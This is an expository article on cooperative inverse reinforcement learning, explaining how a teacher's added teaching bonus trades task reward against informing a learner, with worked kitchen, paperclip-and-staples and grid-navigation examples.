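# Teaching bonuses in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: how an agent behaves when it is rewarded both for the task and for informing its learner

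## A teacher who knows the reward and a learner who does not

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of two agents who work towards the same goal when only one of them knows what it is. The agent who knows the goal, usually a person, is the teacher. The learner, usually a robot, has to work out the goal from what the teacher does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act on what people actually want. Researchers also call it an assistance game, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) do in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

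A teacher who knows the reward has reason to do more than the task when the learner does not know it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone cooking a chicken. Alone, she would cook it in the quickest safe way. In front of a beginner, she might make a point of washing her hands after touching the raw meat, which takes longer but shows the beginner that it matters. A common way to model this is to add a term to the task reward, called a teaching bonus, that rewards the teacher for informing the learner. The teacher's behavior then depends a good deal on how the bonus measures information, how heavily it counts, and whether the teacher has the right picture of the learner.

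### A decision problem in a kitchen

The standard description of a task in this field is a Markov decision process. When a woman makes coffee, for example, the *state* is everything about the kitchen that matters for what can happen next, including where she stands, whether the pot is full and what is in the cup. In each state she picks an *action*, such as a step towards the fridge, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ.

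Suppose she likes milk, so a cup with milk is worth 10 to her and a black one 9. Black coffee takes three steps, and going to the fridge for milk adds two more. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 9 × 0.9³ ≈ 6.56 for the black cup and 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90 for the milky one. On an ordinary morning she therefore takes her coffee black, because the trip to the fridge takes too long. The two discounted values are *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

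### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An onlooker who does not know her taste has the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from her behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Usually more than one reward function fits the behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) describe a world with four states in which the agent keeps heading back to one of them. The reward might be in that state, or in either of two others that the agent sometimes reaches from it by chance. They conclude that the observer should keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one.

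Their method needs a model of how behaviour depends on the reward. Write θ for the reward parameter, the quantity that fixes which reward function is the true one (here, "likes milk" or "likes it black"). The observer assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, which is the Boltzmann model:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

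The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the agent picks only the best action, or picks evenly among several that tie. Bayes' rule then turns a record of states and actions into a belief:

$$P(\theta \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_k,a_k) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i,\theta)$$

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert's policy does not change with what has already happened, and the product is valid only under that assumption. A teacher who adjusts to what the learner has understood so far violates it.

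In the kitchen example, suppose a person who prefers black coffee values a black cup at 10 and a milky one at 5, which gives Q-values of 7.29 and 2.95. With β = 1, a milk drinker goes to the fridge with probability 0.34 and a black-coffee drinker with probability 0.01. An onlooker starts with a belief of 0.50 that the person likes milk. Seeing a trip to the fridge raises that belief to 0.96, while seeing her take her coffee black lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40. A milk drinker who takes her coffee black because it is efficient therefore leaves the onlooker slightly further from the truth.

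The calculation is easy with two hypotheses, but with a continuous space of reward functions, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by using a random sampling method that needs only ratios of probabilities. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Boltzmann rationality as the standard account of the expert, and still has to approximate the belief in all but a few special cases.

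Ramachandran and Amir prove that an observer acting on a belief about the reward should average the possible reward functions, weighted by the belief, and follow the policy that is best for that average. Suppose a robot can serve black or milky coffee equally fast. When its belief in "likes milk" is 0.40, black coffee has an average worth of 9.6 and milky coffee 7.0, so the robot serves the coffee black. At 0.96, black coffee averages about 9.0 and milky coffee about 9.8, so the robot adds milk.

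### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using plain IRL for value alignment, where a robot watches people, infers their reward function and acts on it. The first is that the robot may adopt the human's reward function as its own. In their example, a robot that watches people in the morning could end up wanting coffee itself, which nobody intends. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, and using observation only to improve its knowledge of what that reward is.

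The other flaw goes deeper. IRL takes the behaviour it observes to be an expert demonstration, meaning behaviour that maximises the teacher's own task reward and ignores its effect on the learner's belief. Efficient coffee-making in front of a silent robot is a poor coffee lesson. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. None of that fits the IRL assumption, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make both parties players in one game. A CIRL game is a tuple

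$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

in which H stands for the human teacher and R, as a superscript, for the robot learner.

| Symbol | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒮 | World states, visible to both agents | Positions, pot, cup |
| 𝒜ᴴ, 𝒜ᴿ | Actions of the teacher and of the learner | Walk, pour, fetch milk |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | Probability of the next state, given the current one and both actions | Pouring usually fills the cup |
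| Θ | Possible reward parameters; only the teacher sees the true θ | "Likes milk", "likes it black" |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, the same number for both agents | 10 for the right cup |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | Starting distribution, common knowledge | Even odds on milk |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.9 |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The teacher sees θ. At every step both agents see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. (Lazarski and Fisac use a version in which the teacher moves first within each step and the learner sees the move before replying.) The learner cannot simply read θ off the payments, because its policy takes in only the history of states and actions. The teacher's policy takes in that history and θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted total

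$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

with the average running over θ as well as over chance events in the world. Such a pair is the best that the two could do if they agreed on everything before the teacher learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a real robot is not in that position. It meets people with whom it has agreed nothing, and has to cope with uncertainty about how they will play.

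### Why the belief is enough, and why planning stays hard

When several agents share a reward but hold different information, general algorithms for solving the problem take time that is doubly exponential in its size. CIRL is easier because the only difference in information is that the teacher knows the reward function, which never changes.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the easier problem one would like to solve instead. If a person cooks by a fixed rule and pays no attention to the robot, she is just part of the robot's environment. The robot then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which a single agent cannot see the whole state and keeps a belief about the hidden part. In a CIRL game, the person's actions respond to the robot's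 belief and also change it, so the robot can no longer treat her as just part of its environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker by introducing an imaginary coordinator, a device from the theory of decentralised control. The coordinator sees everything that both agents see, but not θ. It gives the learner an action and gives the teacher a rule with one action for each possible θ, such as "if you like milk, go to the fridge; if not, go to the pot". The teacher takes the action that the rule gives for her own θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can treat her action as evidence about θ and update its belief by Bayes' rule. The result is an ordinary POMDP with |𝒮| × |Θ| hidden states, each a pair (s, θ). Every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP that earns the same total reward.

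It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the learner's belief about θ. The past matters for future rewards only through the current state and what it has revealed about θ, which the belief already contains. The belief is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that together with the current state it contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing the next action. For example, two mornings with different histories but the same kitchen and the same belief pose the same problem.

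Lazarski and Fisac stress that the learner's belief update after an action depends on the teacher's entire policy, including what she would have done if her taste had been different. A trip to the fridge is strong evidence that she likes milk only if people who like black coffee rarely go there. A learner that is wrong about the teacher's policy will compute a wrong belief even if it sees her behaviour perfectly clearly.

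The reduced problem also takes a lot of computation to solve. Because the coordinator hands out rules, it has |𝒜ᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |𝒜ᴿ|, options at every step. With five actions for each agent, that is 3,125 options for four possible reward parameters and almost 49 million for ten. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor, but Lazarski and Fisac still consider planning over beliefs too slow, in general, for a robot to do while it is working. For a variant of the game in which the two agents learn over many repeated rounds, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that efficient algorithms can approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They can't approach a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, that RP and NP differ, is false.

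Researchers therefore often look for best responses instead of the optimal pair. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward given a fixed policy for the other agent. Finding one requires planning for only one agent at a time, and researchers can build a sequence of them. The sequence can start with a teacher who gives expert demonstrations. The learner's best response is to run IRL and act on the result. This is a literal learner, which assumes the teacher is only doing the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games the teacher's best response to a literal learner is no longer the expert demonstration. A pragmatic learner expects a teacher who responds this way, and so assumes that she chooses actions to inform it.

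### Teaching as a by-product and teaching as the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game's definition makes neither an explicit objective. In the kitchen example, if the milk drinker takes her coffee black today, the watching robot will serve it black from tomorrow, and each of those cups is worth 9 to her. If she walks to the fridge for milk, she loses 0.66 today but gets cups worth 10 from tomorrow. Ignoring any discounting between mornings, the extra 1 from a single later cup more than makes up for the walk.

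In the older field of optimal teaching, the learner's progress is the only objective, so the teacher looks for the examples from which the learner will learn best. The model in *Showing versus Doing* is of this type. The more strongly a demonstration would lead an observer to believe in the true reward function, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The model has no separate term for the demonstration's own task reward. In an illustration from Ho and colleagues, the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both fair examples of "even numbers", but a beginner who sees the first will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

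*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) applies the same idea to a robot that teaches people how it behaves. It scores each demonstration by the size of the set of reward functions under which it would be optimal, and a smaller set is better. In one example, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for a move. If the robot takes two extra moves to go around a patch of mud, the detour rules out every reward function in which the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two moves.

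*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two objectives in one setting. A human gives demonstrations, and then either the robot acts and both receive the value it earns, or the robot names a reward function and both receive a score for its accuracy. The objectives differ when knowing more about the reward would not change what the robot does. Naming the reward accurately requires knowing whether milky coffee is worth 10 or 11 to our milk drinker, but the robot pours the same cup either way, so under a shared task reward she has no reason to spend time teaching it the exact value.

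### Task reward plus a weight times informativeness

The teaching bonus sits between these two objectives. In its general form the teacher maximises

$$r' = r + \eta \, I,$$

where r is the task reward, I is some measure of how well the teacher's behaviour informs the learner, and η is the teaching weight (some papers write κ). The weight is an exchange rate: how much task reward the teacher will give up for one unit of I. At η = 0 she gives expert demonstrations. As η grows the task matters less and less, and the limit is optimal teaching.

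Let I be the learner's final belief in the truth, which is one choice among many (Milli and Dragan, for instance, reward each rise in belief as it happens). Black coffee then scores 6.56 + 0.40η and the trip to the fridge 5.90 + 0.96η, so the teacher fetches the milk once η passes about 1.16. This threshold doesn't depend on how long the robot will go on making her coffee, although in the game itself that determines whether the lesson is worth giving. If she moves out tomorrow, the shared reward gives her no reason to teach, but a bonus with η = 2 still sends her to the fridge. With η = 1 she drinks it black even if the robot will serve her for years. Whoever sets η is guessing the value of information, which solving the full game would have given.

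One reason to use a bonus is computational. The teacher's exact best response to a literal learner requires planning over everything the learner might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with a rule that takes a demonstration's total reward and subtracts η times a measure of how far the demonstration strays from what the learner would expect to see under the true reward. Here, the approximation is good if the learner ends up acting well.

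The same formula can also describe people. In *Communication in Action* (2020), Ho, Cushman and colleagues distinguish instrumental goals, which concern the world, from belief-directed goals, which concern what an observer will think. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants the shoes tied and also wants her to learn, and his movements have to serve both aims. A pragmatic learner assumes that the person it observes has both aims, and infers which reward function would have led such a person to move that way. The weight in the formula is then a claim about how people trade the task against teaching. If they trade at a different rate, the learner will misread them, even if the assumed rate would have been sensible.

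Finally, an engineer can give the bonus to an artificial teacher during training. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) train a teacher by reinforcement learning to reach many goals. Each time it reaches one, it tries to infer from its own movements which goal it was pursuing, and it gets extra reward if it is right. No learner takes part at this stage, so the teacher's own policy stands in for the learner's. The bonus therefore rewards demonstrations from which the teacher itself can infer the goal. These will help an actual learner only to the extent that the learner interprets behaviour as the teacher does.

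## Paperclips and staples: a game in which the best teacher gives up reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand to show that a good teacher may give up reward. A person and a robot each take one turn making paperclips, staples or both. The person, who is the teacher, goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

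The reward parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1. It is what one paperclip is worth to the teacher, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, for example, she slightly prefers staples, at 0.51 each. Making p paperclips and q staples earns both agents

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta) q.$$

Only the teacher knows θ. The robot starts with a uniform belief, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

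The teacher makes two items whatever she chooses, but the robot makes 100 items if it splits its production evenly and only 90 if it makes a single kind. The robot therefore does best by splitting evenly when her preference is close to even. On her own turn, however, an even split never earns more reward than making two of the kind she prefers.

The game is a small example of apprenticeship learning, a common way of training robots in which a person demonstrates a task and the robot then does a similar one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship learning as a CIRL game with two phases. In the *learning phase*, the teacher and the learner take turns acting, and the learner can learn from the teacher's actions. In the *deployment phase*, the learner acts alone. In this game, each phase is a single action, and the rewards from both phases are undiscounted.

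### Acting on the average

It is easiest to begin with the robot's turn, which comes last. The robot will see nothing more of the teacher, so it has no reason to pick an action for what it might learn from it. It only needs the action with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is linear in θ, that expectation depends on a single feature of the belief, its mean θ̄:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \bar\theta p + (1-\bar\theta) q.$$

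The robot should therefore act as if θ equaled θ̄. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend this rule to apprenticeship games in general, building on Ramachandran and Amir's proof that an observer should average the possible reward functions. The rule would fail if the robot could still learn during deployment, because an action that looks worse on average might then be worth taking for the information it provides.

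The mean can differ a lot from the most likely value. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 60% to θ = 0.4 and 40% to θ = 0.9. A teacher with the most likely θ prefers staples, but the mean is 0.6, so 90 paperclips are worth 54 in expectation and 90 staples only 36.

In this game the robot should make 90 staples if θ̄ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. At 4/9, for instance, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/9 = 50, the same as the even split.

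### How the robot replies to an expert

An expert considers only her own turn, so she makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three choices are worth 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she makes one of each.

A robot that expects the human to act as an expert runs IRL on her choice. If she makes two staples, its belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, because their expected reward is 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each item. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which earns 50, while 90 of either item would earn 45.

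That last reply depends on a convention, because the chance that θ is exactly 0.5 is zero, and even there an expert could just as well have made something else. The Boltzmann model gives a better justification for the reply. An expert who makes random errors will sometimes make one of each at any θ, and she does so equally often at θ and at 1 − θ. The mean of θ after one of each is therefore 0.5 again, and the robot still splits its production.

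### The teacher's best response

Now suppose the teacher knows that the robot will reply in this way. Her choice settles what both of them make:

| Teacher makes | Robot makes | Reward now | Reward later | Total | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 | 50 | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2θ | 90θ | 92θ | 45.08 |

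She should make one of each when 51 is at least 92(1 − θ) and at least 92θ, which means

$$\frac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \frac{51}{92},$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. An expert would do so only at 0.5.

At θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The teacher makes one of each, worth 1.00, so she gives up 0.02. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples, worth 45.9, it would have made if she had made two staples.

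The trade is much closer near the edges of the interval. At θ = 0.445, an even split by the robot would still earn slightly more than making 90 staples would (50 against 49.95). But to get the robot to split evenly, the teacher would have to give up 0.11 on her own turn to gain 0.05 on the robot's. She therefore makes two staples, and the robot makes 90 staples even though the even split is worth slightly more.

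### Is the new pair stable?

The robot's replies are still the best ones, even though it worked them out for an expert and the teacher no longer behaves like one. After two staples, the robot should now believe that θ is uniform between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so 90 staples are still best. After one of each, θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so 50 of each is still best. Two paperclips give the mirror image of two staples. Because the robot has no reason to change its replies, the teacher has no reason to change her choices. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), calls such a pair of mutual best responses a *pedagogic equilibrium*.

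A literal learner and a pragmatic learner therefore act the same way in this game, although their beliefs differ. After one paperclip and one staple, the literal learner is certain that θ is 0.5, while the pragmatic learner concludes only that θ lies somewhere in the interval. The literal learner's false certainty doesn't change the robot's action, because the robot acts on the mean, which is 0.5 for both. After two staples the means differ, 0.25 against about 0.22, but both are far below 4/9, so the action is still the same.

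The average gain from teaching is modest. (The averages here are arithmetic on the table above, not figures quoted from a paper.) With an expert and a robot that expects one, the average total over all values of θ is 92 × 3/4 = 69. Teaching adds nothing outside the interval. Inside it, the gain rises from zero at the edges to 5 in the middle, which averages out over all θ at

$$2\int_{41/92}^{1/2} \big(51 - 92(1-\theta)\big)\, d\theta = \frac{25}{92} \approx 0.27.$$

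That gain is about 0.4% of 69. It is small because expert demonstration already provides most of the benefit of teaching. If the robot ignored the teacher and always made 50 of each, the average would be 51.5. The gain is larger for the teachers who give the lesson, the 11% or so of possible teachers who fall in the interval. They gain 2.5 on average.

Teaching the robot more about θ would also add little. A robot that knew θ from the start, paired with an expert, would average 69.28, against 69.27 for the pair in equilibrium. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes this kind of comparison as the main use of equilibrium analysis. If the robot still doesn't know something important under even the best pair of policies, the two need more interaction before the robot starts work.

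### What sets the price of a lesson

How much the teacher should give up depends on how much the robot will produce. Multiply the robot's output by k, so that it makes 90k of one kind or 50k of each. Its replies stay the same, because k scales all its options equally. The teacher compares 1 + 50k with (2 + 90k)(1 − θ) and (2 + 90k)θ, and makes one of each when

$$\frac{1+40k}{2+90k} \le \theta \le \frac{1+50k}{2+90k}.$$

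| k | Robot's output | Teaching interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | almost nothing | only 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.8 of one kind or 1 of each | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0.0526 |
| 0.1 | 9 or 5 of each | 0.455 to 0.545 | 0.0909 |
| 1 | 90 or 50 of each | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.1087 |
| 10 | 900 or 500 of each | 0.445 to 0.555 | 0.1109 |
| very large | – | 4/9 to 5/9 | 0.1111 |

The teacher behaves like an expert when the robot makes very little. If it makes a great deal, her own two items hardly matter, so she makes one of each whenever 50 of each is the robot's best option. At k = 1 the interval is already nearly as wide as it will get, so a robot ten times as productive gives the teacher hardly any more reason to teach.

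No one has to choose a teaching weight in this game. In the formula r′ = r + ηI, r is the reward from the teacher's own turn and I is the reward the robot will earn. Both are amounts of the same reward, so η is 1. The shared payoff also determines how to measure information, since a change in the robot's belief is worth exactly what the resulting change in its action earns.

A teaching bonus based on accuracy has neither advantage. Suppose a designer pays the teacher η times a score I, equal to minus the squared error of the robot's estimate, and the robot still expects an expert. Its estimate is 0.25 after two staples and 0.5 after one of each. For θ below 0.5, the teacher makes one of each if

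$$\eta\,\frac{\theta - 0.375}{2} \ge 1 - 2\theta.$$

A weight of 40/13, about 3.08, happens to reproduce the right interval for the original game. The right weight is 1.07 for k = 0.02 and 3.19 for k = 10. The designer has to solve the game to find any of these weights, which makes the bonus unnecessary.

If the weight on the teaching bonus is too large, the teacher can improve the robot's estimate but make its action worse. At η = 20, a teacher with θ = 0.40 makes one paperclip and one staple, which moves the robot's estimate from 0.25 to 0.5 and reduces its error from 0.15 to 0.10. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 54. She loses 0.2 on her own turn and another 4 on the robot's.

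### What the theorem proves

The game proves a theorem: there exist apprenticeship games in which the teacher's best response to a robot running IRL is not an expert demonstration. With πᴱ for the expert's policy and br for a best response,

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

An anonymous conference reviewer told Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that the proof in their supplement did not sound mathematically right. The decision rules Hadfield-Menell later wrote out in his dissertation match those derived above, so the counterexample holds, and one counterexample is enough to prove a theorem of the form "there exist games".

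Expert demonstrations may still be the right way to teach in other games. Another reviewer asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues whether the result came from giving the teacher and the robot different actions, and in this game it does. If the robot could also make only two items, making one of each would never beat making two of the preferred kind, and the robot could learn everything it needed from the expert's choice. If the teacher could make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, she would get the most reward from her own production by splitting it in exactly the cases where the robot should. The same problem could also arise when the learner has the same actions as its teacher but must act in a different situation, where it needs to know something the expert had no reason to show.

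The robot's starting belief matters too. A third reviewer found it strange to assume that both agents know the distribution θ is drawn from. Suppose both know that θ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, with everything else unchanged. After an expert makes two staples, the robot's mean for θ is 0.45, just above 4/9, so it makes 50 of each. It does the same after every other choice. The teacher can't change the robot's action, so her best response is the expert demonstration, and the theorem's inequality becomes an equality.

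The pair is then an equilibrium with an average total of 51.10, but another equilibrium earns 51.96. In that one, the teacher makes two staples only when θ is below 41/92. After seeing them, the robot's mean estimate of θ is about 0.42, so it makes 90 staples. Both agents follow the mirror-image rule for paperclips. Neither agent can move from the first equilibrium to the better one by changing its policy alone, so a designer who starts from an expert teacher and computes one best response after another would stop at the worse pair.

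### Agreeing on what a demonstration means

Even the original game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the teacher makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. A teacher with θ = 0 then makes two paperclips, which are worth nothing to her, and gets 90 staples in return. If she made two staples, she would earn 2 and then receive 90 worthless paperclips. So she keeps to the reversed code, as does a robot that knows she is using it. The average total is 68.28, less than the 69 that an expert earns with a literal learner, even though the expert and the literal learner are not in equilibrium.

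So reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee good teaching. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note on how the two agents could reach an equilibrium over time, acknowledges this limitation of its result and leaves open how to ensure that the equilibrium is efficient.

The greater danger is that the teacher and the robot use different codes. If the teacher with θ = 0 uses the reversed code and the robot does not, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total reward is 0 instead of 92. Hadfield-Menell says in his interview with Filan that a code can carry a great deal of information, but if the two sides read it differently, there is no limit to how badly the robot may do. He considers ordinary demonstrations much more robust, because they rely only on people doing roughly what they want. In this game, for example, if the robot expects a teacher who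 makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but meets an ordinary expert, the pair still earns 69.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how to choose among several optimal pairs and how two independent agents would reach an equilibrium at all. The teacher in their proof knows exactly how the robot draws its conclusions, and both sides can compute the solution. The theorem therefore does not establish their prediction about people, which is that we should expect experienced users to give demonstrations designed for fast learning. Hadfield-Menell offers Filan some informal support for this prediction. He says that some people avoid clicking on a recommendation because they know they will get more of the same, and that he can give robots better demonstrations because he knows which mistakes their inference is likely to make.

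Few users have that knowledge, and most tasks are larger than this game, which has only three actions on each side. A computer can try every pair of policies in a game this small. For much larger tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate the teacher's best response, which again required someone to choose a weight.

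## Grid navigation: a bonus for showing the features the learner expects

On a map, a demonstration is a path. A teacher who can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, has 5¹⁰ ways to spend ten steps, almost ten million. She can't compare them all, as she could in the paperclip game, and planning over the robot's beliefs is slow too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use an approximation that works for tasks in which the reward is linear in θ.

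### Feature counts

In a linear task, each state s is described by a list of numbers φ(s), called its *features*. A feature might be 1 on a certain square and 0 elsewhere, or fade with distance from a landmark. The reward parameter θ holds one weight per feature, and the reward in a state is φ(s)·θ, the sum of each feature times its weight. Adding up the features along a path τ gives its *feature counts* φ(τ), so the path's total reward is φ(τ)·θ.

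Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, an imitator that matches a demonstrator's counts will do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true weights. But many sets of weights can lead to the same counts, so an IRL algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

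The robot in the navigation experiments uses maximum-entropy IRL, an algorithm that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It assumes that a path becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

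Here β is the rationality parameter and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The Boltzmann model from the kitchen example applies the same idea to single actions, which can give different probabilities. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the single-action model gives one route 50% and the other two, which split from each other later, 25% each.

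To fit θ, the robot looks for the weights that make the path it saw most likely. Write φ_θ for the feature counts it would expect, on average, from a teacher with weights θ. The slope of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta) = \beta\,\big(\phi(\tau) - \phi_\theta\big).$$

The robot raises a feature's weight if the teacher visits that feature more often than the robot expected, and lowers it if she visits less often. It stops when the observed and expected counts agree. So if the teacher could show exactly the counts φ_θ for her true weights, those weights would fit the demonstration perfectly, as would any others that produce the same counts.

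### The rule

This suggests what an instructive path should look like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the teacher choose

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \;\; \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the reward she earns along her path. The second is the teaching bonus, written as a penalty. It equals the teaching weight η times the sum of the squared differences between the expected and demonstrated counts of each feature. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the squared length of the slope above at the true weights, so it measures how strongly a demonstration pushes the robot away from those weights. She can rarely bring the sum to zero, because φ_θ is an average over many possible paths and she can show only one.

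As before, η = 0 gives an expert demonstration, while at a very large η she takes the path whose counts come closest to φ_θ, however little it earns. For values in between, completing the square shows that she picks the path whose counts lie nearest to

$$\phi_\theta + \frac{\theta}{2\eta}.$$

In other words, she aims at what the robot expects, shifted somewhat towards higher reward, and the shift shrinks as η grows.

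As an illustration (the numbers are invented), suppose a map has two peaks, worth 1.0 and 0.8 per visit, and nothing else of value. A robot that knew these weights would expect five visits to the first peak and three to the second. The teacher is choosing between two paths:

| Path | Visits | Reward | Squared distance from (5, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | (9, 0) | 9.0 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 9 − 25η |
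| Instructive | (4, 4) | 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 7.2 − 2η |

The scores are equal when 1.8 = 23η, so the teacher switches to the instructive path once η exceeds about 0.078. If the robot starts from the true weights, the expert path pushes its weights in the direction (4, −3). The robot raises the weight of the first peak and lowers that of the second because it infers that the teacher is avoiding the second peak. The instructive path pushes the weights only in the direction (−1, 1).

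Even that small push is an error, since equal visits make the second peak look better than it is. If the map also allowed a path with visits (5, 3), it would score 7.4 at every η and always beat the (4, 4) path. The bonus rewards her for showing each peak about as often as the robot expects from someone with her tastes. Showing the second peak too much or too little lowers her score.

### The experiment

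Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a two-dimensional grid. The teacher starts in the middle of the map and moves while the robot watches. Halfway through the game, the robot takes over from a random square. Each feature is a radial basis function, a bump that is highest at its centre and fades with distance, and the robot knows where the centres are. The feature weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, so a bump may be worth seeking or avoiding.

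Because the robot starts from a random square, it may need to know about places that an expert never visits. If it started where the teacher did and had as many steps, it could earn as much as she did by matching her counts, and the expert's path would be the best one to match. In the two-peak illustration, suppose the robot starts on the second peak with nine steps left. Staying there earns 7.2. If it believes the second peak is worthless, it heads for the first, and if the walk leaves time for only five visits there, it earns 5.

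A figure in the paper shows this difference on one map with two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the higher one and stays. The robot learns little from that path except where the maximum is. The instructive path visits both areas, and the reward map the robot infers from it looks much more like the true one.

The main experiment compared the two teachers on maps with 3 features and on maps with 10, using the same 500 sampled sets of weights for both teachers so that a lucky draw could not favour either. The main outcome measure was regret, the reward lost because the robot acts on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. The second was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the path distributions that the maximum-entropy model predicts under the inferred and true weights, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The third was the straight-line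 distance between the inferred and true rewards.

The instructive teacher did better on all three measures, with F above 962 and p below 0.0001 for each. An F value compares the difference between the teachers with the variation left after accounting for the other factors. Values this high mean the advantage was very consistent, but they don't give its size in reward, and in a simulation a researcher can raise F by sampling more weights. On the second and third measures, the gap between the teachers was larger with 3 features than with 10, though the instructive teacher did better with both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that three features are easier to teach.

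The three measures were only loosely correlated (Cronbach's α, a statistic that approaches 1 when measures move together, was 0.47). A robot could estimate the true rewards closely and still act rather badly, as in the paperclip game, where a better estimate led to a worse action. The regret result is therefore the most valuable of the three, because the rule does not optimise regret directly.

### How rational the learner thinks the teacher is

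A second experiment varied the β that the robot assumes and measured the regret under the instructive teacher. Regret was lowest at intermediate values.

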